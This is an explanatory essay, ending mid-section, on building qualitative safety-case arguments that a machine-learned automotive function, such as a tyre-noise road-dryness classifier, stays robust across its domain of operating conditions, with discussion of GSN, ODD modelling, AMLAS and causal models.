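# Qualitative arguments that a machine-learned function is robust across its operating conditions

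## Safety cases, operating conditions and two senses of robustness

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. In many industries, engineers must write one and reviewers must accept it. For conventional software, the argument can use a specification of what the program should do. A machine-learned function (ML function) is a function learned from data, together with the processing before and after it. Training data replace much of that specification, and the function must work in far more conditions than anyone can test. One response is a qualitative argument, which gives reasons for a claim without deriving a failure probability. Experts list the conditions the function will meet and explain why it should keep working across them.

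In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Chassis Control Functions*, Burton, Kurzidem and colleagues built such an argument for a function that classifies the sound of a car's tyres. Microphones in the wheel housings record the sound, and the function reports whether the road is dry, meaning that nothing lies between tyre and road. The chassis control system uses this to estimate the car's grip. Wrongly reporting "dry" is dangerous, while wrongly reporting "not dry" only makes the car unnecessarily cautious. "Not dry" is therefore the safe default, meaning the output, or refusal to give one, that makes the system act conservatively.

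### What a safety case contains

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) defines an argument as a "connected series of claims intended to establish an overall claim". Each claim is supported by further claims, and the last claims in the chain are supported by evidence such as a test report or an analysis. A claim has to be true or false. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) cites a stricter definition from an ISO standard, in which a claim states limits on the value of a clearly defined property and on the uncertainty about that value. "The function is robust" does not meet this definition, because engineers use "robust" for more than one property and the sentence does not specify the conditions.

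Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, presents the argument as a diagram. It has six main elements, which the table illustrates with examples for the tyre-noise function.

| Element | Shape | Role | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | The function does not report "dry" on a wet road in any listed condition |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How the sub-claims support the claim | Argue over each factor in turn: tyre, surface, weather |
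| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence | Report on the wet-road tests |
| Context | Box with rounded ends | The scope of a claim, or information needed to read it | The list of operating conditions |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement that the author deliberately leaves without support | Drivers fit only tyre sizes in current production |
| Justification | Oval marked J | A reason for a choice in the argument | The three factors account for the recorded sound |

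An arrow with a solid head runs from a claim to whatever supports it, and an arrow with a hollow head runs from a claim to its context. The arrows may not form a loop, so no claim can support itself. An author who places two sub-claims beneath a goal is asserting that together they are enough to establish it. An assumption applies to the whole branch below the point where it is introduced, so one false assumption can undermine much otherwise sound work. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns that GSN only documents an argument and does not make it true. The notation does help a reviewer point to the step that seems too weak.

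Picardi, Paterson and colleagues present a reusable GSN template for ML components in *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*. The top claim is that the model satisfies its safety requirements in the defined operating context. Verification results supply the evidence, and the context consists of the operating environment, the requirements, the model itself, and the data for development and testing. High accuracy supports the claim only where it bears on a requirement that engineers have derived from the hazards of the whole system. The template is one branch of a larger safety case, which also includes claims about how engineers integrate, monitor and update the component. Picardi and colleagues attach a separate confidence argument to the evidence and to each item of context, giving reasons to trust that item.

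### Operating conditions and the domain model

The operating environment is the most important item of context for a claim of robustness. An operating condition is a state of the surroundings or the equipment in which the function must work, such as heavy rain or a worn tyre. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which designers intend an automated system to operate. They usually write it in terms that suit the whole vehicle, such as road types, weather and speeds. The domain model describes those conditions in the detail that the ML function needs, as a structured list of factors, their ranges and their feasible combinations.

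An ODD might cover all paved roads in any weather. This is too coarse for a function that works from sound, because tyres of different rubber may sound different on the same road in the same rain. Burton and colleagues therefore broke "tyre" down into rubber mixture, pressure, dimensions and other properties, and kept only physically possible values.

Most of the difficulty comes from combinations of factors. Ten factors with five values each give 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations, and a team that tested a hundred a day would need more than 260 years. Tests can reach only a small share of such a domain model. This share is called coverage, and it depends heavily on what is counted. In the same example, five well-chosen tests can include every value of every factor, which gives complete coverage of values but almost no coverage of combinations. The untested combinations may include a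 triggering condition (called a "triggering event" in earlier texts), which is an operating condition that exposes a weakness of the function and can lead to a hazard.

### Two senses of robustness

Perturbation robustness means that the output stays acceptable when the input changes slightly. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) uses "robustness" in this sense only, and includes both natural disturbances, such as sensor noise, and deliberate manipulation by an attacker. Researchers usually measure perturbation robustness around one input at a time, asking how far that input can move in any direction before the output becomes wrong. Robustness across conditions means that the output stays acceptable as operating conditions vary over the whole domain model.

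When a car drives on dry asphalt, its microphone may add a little electrical hiss to the recording. This changes the recording only slightly, so a function with perturbation robustness still reports "dry". If the car then turns onto dry cobbles, the right answer is still "dry", but the sound is different throughout. A guarantee about every recording within a small distance of the asphalt recording does not cover the recording made on cobbles.

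A function can have either property without the other. One that always reports "dry" is perfectly robust to perturbations but wrong on every wet road. If the domain model omits attackers, a function may also give acceptable outputs on every road and tyre in the model and still fail on a recording that an attacker has imperceptibly altered. The distinction between the two properties is not sharp. Burton includes poor weather among the sources of slight changes, which fits light drizzle in front of a camera better than a cloudburst. Burton and colleagues rely on both properties. They say that their algorithm tolerates small perturbations, and argue separately that the classifier withstands changes in the operating environment and differences between test cars and customers' cars.

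Generalisation is a further property, though the word is often used to mean robustness across conditions. It is how well a learned function performs on inputs absent from its training data. Engineers commonly measure it as an average over fresh data of the same kind, and that average can be high even if the function fails throughout one rare condition. Robustness across conditions requires acceptable output in that condition too. In a failure analysis for a pedestrian detector, Burton distinguishes lack of robustness, which he attributes to the network's sensitivity to minor changes in the input, from lack of generalisation, which he attributes partly to an incomplete specification. His analysis has no separate row for robustness across conditions. The closest row is lack of generalisation, for which one of his metrics is coverage of the ODD model.

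When a car meets a surface outside the ODD, or when inputs drift away from the training data over time (distributional shift), the engineers want the system to recognise the unfamiliar input and fall back on the safe default rather than try to give a correct answer. Burton accordingly addresses distributional shift with detection at run time and lists no design-time measure against it. If the experts left a condition inside the ODD out of the domain model, the car will still be allowed to drive in that condition, but the argument gives no reason to expect a safe output.

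### The claim as a formula

Burton expresses the safety claim as a contract, in which a guarantee must hold whenever certain assumptions do:

$$\forall i \in I.\; A(i) \Rightarrow G(i, M_S(i))$$

Here *I* is the set of all possible inputs and *i* is any one of them. ∀ means "for every", and ⇒ means "implies". *A(i)* is true when the input satisfies the assumptions about the operating domain and the technical system. For the tyre-noise function, the assumptions might be that the road and tyre lie within the domain model and that the microphones work. *M_S* is the ML system, including the trained model and its post-processing, and *M_S(i)* is its output for the input *i*. *G(i, M_S(i))* is true when that output is acceptable for that input.

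For the tyre-noise function, *G* could be the condition that the output is not "dry" if the road is not dry. Sound alone may not be enough to determine whether the road is dry, so *i* is best read as the recording together with the situation that produced it. This condition allows the function to report "not dry" on a dry road. A function that always reported "not dry" would therefore satisfy it but be useless, so engineers need a separate requirement for usefulness. Defining *G* takes work in other applications too. Burton points out that "detect a pedestrian in the road" is too vague until engineers have specified the distance, how much of the person may be hidden, and how many consecutive misses the system can tolerate before it acts unsafely.

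When *A(i)*, the left-hand side of the implication, is false, the implication is true regardless of the output. Narrow assumptions therefore make the contract easier to satisfy but less useful. Burton leaves it to additional arguments to show that the assumptions are valid and stay valid in operation. This is hard to show for a claim of robustness across operating conditions, because the assumptions contain the domain model.

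Nobody can check the contract for every input, and Burton accepts that engineers have to infer it from evidence. His quantitative version demands less of the function:

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in I,\; A(i) \land G(i, M_S(i))} P_{ODD}(i)}{\sum_{i \in I,\; A(i)} P_{ODD}(i)} \;\ge\; AC$$

*P_ODD(i)* is the probability of encountering input *i* within the ODD, and these probabilities add up to 1 over all inputs. The symbol ∧ means "and". The denominator is the total probability of the inputs that satisfy the assumptions, and the numerator is the total probability of those for which the guarantee also holds. The quotient is therefore the probability that *G* holds, given *A*. *AC* is the acceptance value, the lowest tolerable probability. At *AC* = 0.999, the function may break its guarantee on one input in a thousand, with each input weighted by how often it occurs.

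That weighting can decide whether a function passes. Suppose a function meets its guarantee on 90% of inputs from wet cobbles and on 99.99% of all others. Where wet cobbles make up 0.1% of driving, the overall figure is 99.98% and the function passes at *AC* = 0.999. In an old town where they make up 5%, the figure is 99.49% and it fails. If one failure in ten on wet cobbles is unacceptable, a claim of robustness across conditions is false in both places, even where the function passes.

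In practice, Burton substitutes a measured failure rate, which is the number of failures divided by the number of inputs tried. This calculation treats all inputs as equally probable, so the tests have to match the mix of conditions on the road. A lower tolerable failure rate requires a more precise estimate, and for road vehicles the necessary test distance soon becomes very long.

### Why engineers argue qualitatively

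Two standards for road vehicles are relevant to an ML function, and they take different approaches. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, meaning hazards from malfunctions such as hardware faults or programming errors. Engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often the car is exposed to it and how well a driver could control it, then use these ratings to assign an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D. For software, the level guides the choice of development and test methods but does not set a failure rate that the software must achieve. Assessors look instead for good properties, such as freedom from division by zero, and for methods that can establish them.

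ISO 21448, which deals with the safety of the intended functionality, covers systems that work as built but do not perform well enough, as when a camera-based detector misses a pedestrian in poor light. It also covers misuse that designers could reasonably foresee, and it requires quantitative acceptance criteria and validation targets. An ML function falls under both standards because it is software and its characteristic errors are limits of performance. Burton and colleagues, who worked with the preliminary 2019 edition, ISO/PAS 21448, found that neither standard specified how detailed a domain model must be or when statistical testing may stop. They argued qualitatively that the function was robust over the conditions in the domain model, and used field tests and other measures to check the assumptions behind that model.

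A more basic reason is that, as Burton holds, nobody can ever characterise the input distribution *P_ODD* perfectly for something as complex as autonomous driving, so any failure rate is only an approximation. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* cites Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between decisions under risk, where people know the possible futures and their probabilities, and decisions under uncertainty, where they know only the possible futures. Engineers who have a domain model but no frequencies are deciding under uncertainty. For example, they know that wet cobbles exist but not how often their customers will drive on them. They can still build a qualitative argument from the list of conditions.

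Whether it should is open to dispute. According to the same article, safety assurance should avoid decisions under uncertainty and aim for decisions under risk wherever certainty is out of reach. Burton, the first author of the tyre-noise paper, later concluded that ML will require statistical arguments about residual failure rates. His own point about *P_ODD* limits what such arguments can establish, though an approximate rate may still show that a function is clearly not good enough.

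A qualitative argument may also contain numbers. Burton and colleagues measured accuracy, precision and recall, and used minimum accuracies on all their validation datasets as acceptance criteria. These figures measure performance only on the recordings in the datasets. To turn an accuracy of, say, 99% into a failure rate on the road, engineers would also have to show that the datasets contain each condition in the same proportion as drivers meet it. A qualitative argument omits that step and uses the measurements as reasons to think the function is robust. For example, if the function does as well on worn tyres as on new ones, tread depth is unlikely to be a weakness. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* observes that real assurance arguments mix quantitative evidence with qualitative reasoning. As a result, the level of residual risk they have established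 is not always obvious, and determining it often depends on expert judgement.

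## A case report: recognising dry roads from tyre noise

Burton and colleagues presented the tyre-noise case at SAFECOMP, a computer safety conference, in York in September 2021. Four of the seven authors worked at Fraunhofer IKS, a research institute in Munich, and three at the carmaker Porsche. Earlier versions of the function already helped to tune the chassis. The developers wanted to give it more influence over the car, which would make its mistakes more dangerous, so they needed an argument that it was safe enough.

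### The function and its safety requirement

The function filters out disturbances, such as the impact of loose gravel, from the sound in the wheel housings, and a classifier then labels the road "dry" or "not dry" while the car is moving. Chassis and powertrain systems use the result as an additional source of information about grip, for example to adjust the suspension or the spoiler. The developers chose machine learning because they could not describe the sounds of all roads well enough for a conventional program, and because the function had to respond within strict time limits.

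In the earlier versions, the chassis control system limited how far a "dry" report could change the car's behaviour. The hazard analysis under ISO 26262 therefore rated the function QM (quality management), which means ordinary quality procedures are enough. The developers then considered relaxing the limits to get more benefit from the function. With looser limits, a wrong "dry" report could do more harm, so the requirement never to report "dry" on a road that is not dry rose to ASIL B.

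ASIL B is the second-least demanding of the four integrity levels. Burton and colleagues do not publish the ratings of severity, exposure and controllability that led to it. They followed the ASIL B guidelines for hardware and program code, but most of the published case is about sounds that the function could misjudge even when it runs as built.

The function can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways:

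| Road | Report | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | "Dry" | The car makes full use of the grip |
| Dry | "Not dry" | The car is more cautious than it needs to be |
| Not dry | "Not dry" | The car is suitably cautious |
| Not dry | "Dry" | The car relies on grip that may not be there |

Only the last outcome violates a safety goal. A layer of ice or wet leaves makes a road "not dry" just as water does.

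### From domain analysis to safety case

Neither ISO 26262 nor ISO/PAS 21448 offered a complete method for ML, so Burton and colleagues extended the ISO 26262 development process with ideas from ISO/PAS 21448. Their process has three phases (domain analysis, system design, and verification and validation), and the safety case draws on all three. The team went through the phases repeatedly because, for example, a different type of sensor changes which properties of the surroundings matter, and the team may have to restrict what the function does if it cannot support an assumption.

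In the domain analysis, the team looked for conditions that could produce a false "dry", drawing on their knowledge of microphones and signal processing and their experience with the QM version. They identified three main influences on the sound: the tyres, the road surface and the medium it travels through. They broke these down into the properties that make up the domain model, and experts judged which combinations the tests could leave out.

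For the design phase, the team divided the system into four stages (sense, understand, decide and act) and asked where errors could enter. The microphones record only part of the frequency spectrum, measurement is never perfect, and compression loses some of the signal. The team analysed the compression losses mathematically and used the analysis as evidence in the safety case. At the "understand" stage, two different road conditions may sound alike, which is aleatoric uncertainty (uncertainty in the situation itself). The trained model may also be a poor approximation of the real relation between sound and road, which is epistemic uncertainty (uncertainty from limited knowledge).

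The classifier reduces each recording to a set of features and measures their distance from a prototype, a learned pattern that represents a dry road. It outputs "dry" if the distance is below a threshold and "not dry" otherwise. A learned adjustment shifts the prototype to suit the current situation.

Verification and validation had four objectives. The team wanted to confirm the assumptions behind the design, to evaluate the function under known triggering conditions, to estimate the potential for unknown ones, and to find out how the function would respond if an unknown one occurred. They assigned four kinds of work to these objectives:

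- analysis of the learning technique, including expert examination of the prototypes;
- simulation with recorded and synthetic sound, to which they could add noise;
- structured tests based on the domain model;
- field tests on test tracks and public roads.

When a field test produced an anomaly that the domain model could not explain, the team revised the model. They also added difficult cases from the road to the regression tests, which engineers rerun after every change.

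Much of the evidence came from analyses, simulations and tests that engineers had already done on the QM version without these objectives in mind. Burton and colleagues matched the existing results to the new objectives, reused those that fitted, and called for further tests and documents to fill the gaps. Without the explicit argument, the many test reports might have looked sufficient.

The team recorded the safety case in Goal Structuring Notation. They used it mainly for discussion among themselves, though they also had outside assessors in mind. At the top level, it makes these claims:

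- The team understands the domain well enough, and the technical safety requirements are therefore complete.
- The chosen ML technique is capable of the task.
- The training data cover the critical conditions.
- The trained function performs well enough.
- The classifier is robust against changes in the operating environment and against differences between the test cars and later vehicles.

One branch under the claim about the technique covers its strengths, and another covers its known weaknesses, which are substantial, and their countermeasures. A single prototype for "dry" generalises poorly, and the adjustment could not make up for this on completely new types of road surface. The adjustment also sometimes moved the prototype slightly towards the region of non-dry roads, which made a false "dry" more likely. The classifier's only indication of certainty is the distance to the prototype,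 which does not fully reflect how the features relate to one another. Burton and colleagues proposed methods for the function to estimate its own uncertainty and detect unfamiliar input during operation, but they do not report having built them. They accepted that, because of these weaknesses, much still had to be shown through the training data and the validation results.

### The robustness argument in six premises

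Burton and colleagues present parts of their qualitative argument for robustness in different places. Their reasons can be reconstructed as six premises, but the numbering and wording are not theirs.

1. The domain model names every factor that matters.
2. The model responds smoothly to changes in its input.
3. What the model has learned matches known physics.
4. Untested combinations of factors behave like tested ones.
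5. Field tests would reveal a missing factor.
6. The safe default absorbs the remaining doubt.

If all six hold, there is good reason to believe that the function will not report "dry" on a non-dry road anywhere in the domain model.

Premise 1, that the list of factors is complete, rests on the domain analysis. An outsider can hardly check it, because Burton and colleagues name only a few of the properties in their model. Related work shows what a reviewer might ask about. In *Indirekte Schätzung des Fahrbahnnässegrads zur Detektion von gefährlichen Fahrzuständen*, a doctoral thesis on estimating how wet a road is, Schmiedel (2023) used vibration sensors on the car body to detect water thrown up by the tyres. He found that the car's speed and the tread pattern also affect the spray. The tyre-noise paper names tread depth as a factor the team investigated but does not name speed, though the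 adjustment of the prototype may take speed into account as part of the "context information" it uses.

Burton and colleagues support smoothness (premise 2) by pointing to the simplicity of the classifier. They argue that, unlike a neural network, it has no region where a small change to one feature could drastically and unexpectedly change the output. The reported result still switches from "dry" to "not dry" at the threshold, but the distance compared with that threshold changes gradually.

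For premise 3, the match with physics, engineers checked that the prototypes looked like dry and non-dry roads. The premise guards against a classifier that gives right answers for a bad reason, such as a rattle that happened to occur only in the car used for wet-road recordings. A physical explanation gives some reason to expect the same answers elsewhere. *Water Music*, an article in Porsche's magazine *Christophorus*, offers such an explanation for a different wet-road system, which reportedly ignores sand, dirt and pebbles because their frequency pattern differs from that of water.

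The argument depends mostly on premise 4, because nearly all combinations remain untested. For tyre dimensions, the team tested only the smallest and largest sizes, and it left out other combinations when it could find no interaction between the factors that would affect performance. Smoothness helps here, but it concerns how the classifier responds to a sound, not how the tyre and road produce it. If a medium-width tyre made the wheel housing resonate but narrow and wide tyres did not, tests of the two extremes would miss the resonance. The classifier could then be wrong even if it responded perfectly smoothly to its input.

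The field tests in premise 5 check the list of factors in premise 1. They can reveal a missing factor only if it occurs during the tests and affects the output enough for someone to notice. Both the experts and the test drivers could miss a rare factor. Some doubt therefore remains after the first five premises, and Burton and colleagues rely on the safe default to address it.

### How far the safe default reaches

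The function can report "not dry" at any moment, and the car can keep driving. An existing Porsche system gives an idea of what the driver would lose if the road were in fact dry. Porsche's *High driving stability even in the rain* (2019) describes Wet Mode, a feature of the 911 sports car, and does not mention machine learning. Acoustic sensors in the front wheel housings detect spray. When they detect a wet road, stability and traction control intervene earlier, and the display recommends that the driver switch to Wet Mode. In that mode, the engine builds up torque more gently, and the rear spoiler extends from 90 km/h. Maximum power and top speed stay the same. On a dry road, a driver with these settings would lose some responsiveness but would be in no danger.

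If the Wet Mode sensors fail to detect water, the car keeps its normal settings and the driver gets no warning, whereas the tyre-noise function needs positive evidence that the road is dry before it allows the more demanding settings. An unfamiliar sound is usually far from the "dry" prototype, so the function outputs "not dry". The classifier's poor generalisation therefore causes a loss of performance rather than a safety problem, at least on surfaces that do not sound like a familiar dry road.

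Burton and colleagues added two further precautions. When predictions conflict, the function selects "not dry". It also combines samples from several sensors over several time steps before it reports "dry". To see what this can achieve, suppose that a car has four microphones, that each mistakes a wet road for a dry one in one sample out of ten, and that all four must agree. If their errors are independent, all four will be wrong together in only one sample out of 10,000, and agreement over two successive samples would reduce this to one in a hundred million. (These figures are invented, as are those that follow.)

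Voting and pooling protect well against brief disturbances at one wheel, but poorly against a triggering condition that affects all the wheels for as long as it lasts. The four wheels usually have the same kind of tyre and run on the same road, so their errors can have a common cause. If one wet stretch in ten has a surface that sounds dry through every microphone, the function will report "dry" on one wet stretch in ten, however many samples it combines. A condition missing from the domain model could easily affect all the wheels in this way.

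The precautions also reduce performance. If each microphone independently gives a wrong "not dry" result in 5% of samples on a dry road, at least one of the four will do so in about 18.5% of them. Burton and colleagues describe a noticeable trade-off between safety and performance. They could choose safety because the unnecessary caution harms nobody.

Premise 6 is therefore only partly true. The default handles doubt that shows up in the signal, as a conflict between sensors or a large distance from the prototype. It doesn't help when a non-dry road sounds dry. If smooth ice sounded like smooth dry asphalt, the microphone signals would agree, the distance would be small, and the function would report "dry". Protection would then have to come from the domain model, the tests and the limits in the chassis control system. Those limits restrict the harm from a wrong "dry" whatever the road sounds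 like, and the project was considering how far to relax them.

Many functions have no default as good as "not dry". If a function that triggers emergency braking for pedestrians fails to brake, the car may hit someone, but if it brakes hard when no pedestrian is there, a car behind may run into the back. Neither output is safe in every situation, so the designers cannot choose one for all cases of doubt.

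Records from the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), show that unnecessary braking is a real hazard. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* covers an estimated 295,125 Honda cars whose emergency braking could activate without cause. The agency counted 475 reports after removing duplicates, and listed three crashes or fires, eight injuries and no deaths. FOX 5 DC's *US probing 295K Honda vehicles over inadvertent automatic emergency braking* reported on the investigation in January 2025. The counts do not establish whether a learned function was at fault, but sudden braking endangers following traffic whatever triggers it.

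In contrast, NHTSA closed an investigation of Tesla because the demonstrated hazard to drivers was low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026) adds that reported incidents fell after software updates, to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025. NHTSA also found that the braking generally created no significant risk of a rear-end collision. How hard the car brakes evidently matters, so a system that slows gently when in doubt may have a partial default, although gentle braking will not always be enough to save a real pedestrian.

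The regulator has to consider both missed detections and false braking. According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the agency proposed in November 2026 to give large manufacturers until September 2031 to meet a stricter braking standard. Early tests had shown that current systems do not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. The agency also asked for data on false braking and the risks of unexpected braking. A more sensitive detector may miss fewer pedestrians but brake unnecessarily more often, and both errors can be dangerous.

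A driver-assistance system can sometimes leave the decision to the driver, which restores a kind of default, but only if the driver is paying attention. *Safety assurance under uncertainty* (Burton, 2022) discusses the 2018 collision of an Uber test vehicle with a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The automated system failed to detect the pedestrian correctly, and the safety driver failed to notice that the system was not working properly. A driverless car has no such fallback, and stopping abruptly on a busy road is also hazardous.

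### Open questions and missing results

Burton and colleagues concede that they could not settle the two questions the standards left open: how detailed a domain model must be and when testing may stop. Whether the training data look complete depends on the model's level of detail. A few recordings cover every value of tread depth if the model distinguishes only new and worn tyres, but the same recordings leave gaps if it divides tread depth into steps of a millimetre. Burton and colleagues expected that field validation would always be needed to confirm that the model was detailed enough.

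They also recommend that a qualified third party examine the strength of their arguments. They call their safety case convincing but report no third-party assessment. They are more cautious about other applications, and say that qualitative arguments for robustness are harder to produce for deep neural networks because the calculations are complex and opaque.

The paper gives no figures for error rates, test counts, test distances or the minimum accuracies. It includes only the upper level of the safety case and an extract about the choice of technique. Some of the missing material may be commercially sensitive. A reader can still assess how the argument fits together, but cannot tell how often the function reported "dry" on a wet road, or how many anomalies the field tests produced.

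Abdić, Fridman and colleagues (2015) were more open about the size of their tests on the same task. In *Detecting Road Surface Wetness from Audio*, they trained a neural network to recognise wet roads from tyre sound and evaluated it on 785,826 short audio segments. They used different roads for training and evaluation, so the network could not succeed merely by recognising a particular road. They did not write a safety case. The two publications complement each other, but they concern different models, so they cannot be combined into one argument.

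Later accounts add little about the results, and two later talks by Burton do not discuss the tyre-noise project. In 2022 he concluded that quantitative arguments alone are not feasible, because engineers can neither set the targets with certainty nor show with certainty that a system meets them. In a 2023 seminar, *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, he gave a qualified yes to whether ML will ever be safe enough, saying that it depends on how complex the task is. His examples ranged from linear regression for "virtual sensors" in control algorithms to deep neural networks that recognise pedestrians. The tyre-noise function is much closer to the virtual sensors, because it is a simple model that supplies a control system with an estimate.

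The closest thing to a follow-up is Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe AI Sensors*, a promotional description of work with unnamed partners on a car that uses microphones and an AI model to assess the road. The process has the same three phases as in the 2021 paper, but the engineers also divide the operational design domain by the factors that influence performance, so that they can verify the function statistically, and calculate how many test kilometres and how much scenario coverage they need. This would address the question of when to stop testing, but Fraunhofer IKS give no figures and do not explain how they calculate the required distance.

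## Expert analysis of the operating conditions

The first premise of the robustness argument is that the domain model includes every factor that matters. If experts leave a factor out, it will probably also be missing from the tests and training data that engineers plan from the model. Because the premise rests mainly on expert judgement, a reviewer needs to know how the experts arrived at their list and how anyone could tell if a factor were missing.

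### Building the list

Experts can start with the physics of the sensor and ask what could change the signal before it is recorded. For tyre noise, Burton and colleagues identified the tyre, the surface and the sound path as influences. Experts then split each influence into measurable properties with realistic ranges, and mark the triggering conditions they already know.

Engineers can use physics to identify factors that a general description of traffic would miss. Sound travels at about 331 metres per second in air at 0 °C and about 349 at 30 °C, so the resonant frequencies of an air-filled space such as a wheel housing rise by roughly 5% between a cold day and a hot one. This might matter to a classifier that relies on narrow frequency bands. Burton and colleagues do not name air temperature among their factors, and only tests could show whether it has a noticeable effect. The relevant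 factors can also differ between sensors. For a camera that detects lane markings, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, give ambient temperature as a factor that engineers may be able to leave out.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a University of York method for building the safety case of an ML component alongside the component itself. It suggests looking for variation in the domain, such as differences between patients of different ethnicity; in external influences, such as weather or the limits of a sensor; and in the known ways the chosen technology fails.

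Some relevant factors have little to do with the sensor. Hawkins and colleagues note that models predicting deaths among COVID-19 patients in intensive care are highly sensitive to each hospital's admission criteria, which change with demand and capacity. An expert who considered only the patients' medical condition could easily overlook the number of free beds.

### The stop-sign table

Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, work through AMLAS with an invented example, a camera-based detector for stop signs. Their table of operating conditions has six features:

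| Category | Feature | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Rain | None, low, medium, high |
| Weather | Fog | None, low, medium, high |
| Lighting | Glare angle | None, 0, 30, 60 |
| Lighting | Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark |
| Environment | Obscuration | None, 10%, 50% |
| Environment | Damage | None, minor, severe |

The performance requirement is a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are right, and how well its boxes fit the signs. The robustness requirement applies the same measure and threshold across the features and ranges in the table, which allow 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations.

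Paterson and colleagues evidently intend "over the table" to be stricter than a single score for all conditions pooled together, because they check the score against the threshold as each feature varies and look for the amount of fog at which it drops below. A pooled score could hide poor results in thick fog, just as an overall success rate can hide failures on wet cobbles. Varying one feature at a time says little about fog in the dark, so they also add images that combine difficult conditions.

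The AMLAS argument template has separate claims that the model satisfies its performance requirements and that it satisfies its robustness requirements. Each requirement needs its own verification evidence, so a reviewer can see at once if a team has a good overall score but no evidence for particular conditions.

Shahbeigi and colleagues deliberately join what AMLAS separates. They attach each performance requirement to one or more partial operational domains, which are subsets of the ODD such as "highway in sunshine". They start with one subset and add others, for example the same highway in rain, until together the subsets cover everything in the ODD that is relevant to the ML function. The result is a set of pairs:

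$$\{(\text{requirement}_i,\ \{\text{POD}_j, \ldots, \text{POD}_k\})\}_{i=1}^{N}$$

Here POD stands for partial operational domain and *N* is the number of requirements. Every requirement must then state the conditions in which it applies. Engineers also record the factors they have judged irrelevant, so a reviewer can challenge an exclusion. For example, engineers might exclude ambient temperature as irrelevant to a picture of lane markings, and a reviewer could point out that it affects condensation on a cold lens.

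Both methods still depend on the list of factors. Paterson and colleagues require the safety case to justify that the features are sufficient for the expected environment. They derive the features from an analysis of the domain and from conditions known or expected to affect the detector, and domain experts help set the limits. They offer no test of whether the list is complete, and they describe assuring an ODD's completeness as a subject of ongoing research. AMLAS suggests validating requirements by expert review or simulation, but a simulator can vary only the factors its builders put into it.

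The stop-sign table omits dirt on the lens and blur from the car's own movement. These omissions are minor, since the table is an illustration and Paterson and colleagues call its features "potential". Their example covers two other relevant factors, country and camera type, in the argument about data, so a reviewer who looked only at the table would miss them. The car is meant for British roads, but the training images come from Germany and from a different camera. The engineers remove signs that do not apply in the UK, and argue that the cameras perform comparably and have the same resolution.

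### Coarse levels and vague terms

A domain model can name the right factor but define it too vaguely. The stop-sign table does not specify the boundary between medium and high rain. One team might set it at 4 millimetres an hour and another at 8, and both could report success in "high" rain.

A numerical measure of rain helps only if it captures what affects the function. The tyre-noise function is affected by water on the road, whereas a camera may be affected more by drops on the glass. A road can stay wet long after the rain has stopped, so rainfall per hour would put some wet roads in the "no rain" category.

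The fog test has a similar problem. Paterson and colleagues show an illustrative graph in which the score falls below 0.90 once the simulated fog exceeds 0.5 on the fog model's scale. They argue that the detector meets the robustness requirement if ordinary fog never reaches that level. To use this argument, engineers have to convert 0.5 into a measure such as visibility in metres and know how thick fog gets on the roads in question.

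Different parts of a project may also use the same word differently. Zou (2026) notes in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that perception models, simulators, run-time monitors and safety cases may each encode different operational boundaries. If the simulator only includes rain up to 10 millimetres an hour but the monitor lets the function run in up to 20, the car can operate in rain that was never simulated.

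The level "50% obscured" covers both a branch across the word on the sign and snow along its edge, which may affect a detector quite differently. Finer levels reduce such gaps, but doubling the number of levels for all six features would increase the 1,728 combinations to 110,592. Burton and colleagues reported the right level of detail as an open question even for their much simpler function. Shahbeigi and colleagues suggest leaving out factors that do not affect the ML function. This gives engineers a reason to stop subdividing, but only if they already know which factors those are.

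### Standard vocabularies and causal models

ISO 34503, an international standard published in August 2023, specifies how to describe the ODD of an automated driving system. It arranges the conditions in a hierarchy under scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements such as other traffic. Shahbeigi and colleagues use the same three branches. ASAM OpenODD, from a car-industry standards association, provides a machine-readable format for ODD descriptions so that companies can exchange them. Standards like these make omissions easier to notice because readers can see which branches are empty.

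The objection to operational design domain (ODD) descriptions is that they don't include how the conditions they describe affect behaviour. An ODD description can specify that a car may drive on asphalt in light rain, but not whether rain changes the sound of asphalt more than that of concrete. Burton and colleagues needed this kind of knowledge when they left out combinations of factors that they did not expect to interact.

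Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2026), in *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy*, propose one answer. They build on structural causal models, in which an equation for each variable states what it depends on. A simplified model for tyre noise might be:

$$W = f(R, D, U_W), \qquad S = g(W, T, A, V, U_S), \qquad Y = h(S)$$

The depth of water on the road, *W*, depends on rainfall *R* and drainage *D*. The recorded sound *S* depends on the water, the tyre *T*, the surface *A* and the speed *V*. *Y* is the function's report, "dry" or "not dry". *U_W* and *U_S* stand for influences that the model does not name. (The equations are an illustration and do not come from Zou and colleagues.)

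The equations help to separate causes from coincidences. If a team records most of its wet roads in winter, winter tyres and wet roads will go together in the data:

$$P(W > 0 \mid T = \text{winter}) > P(W > 0)$$

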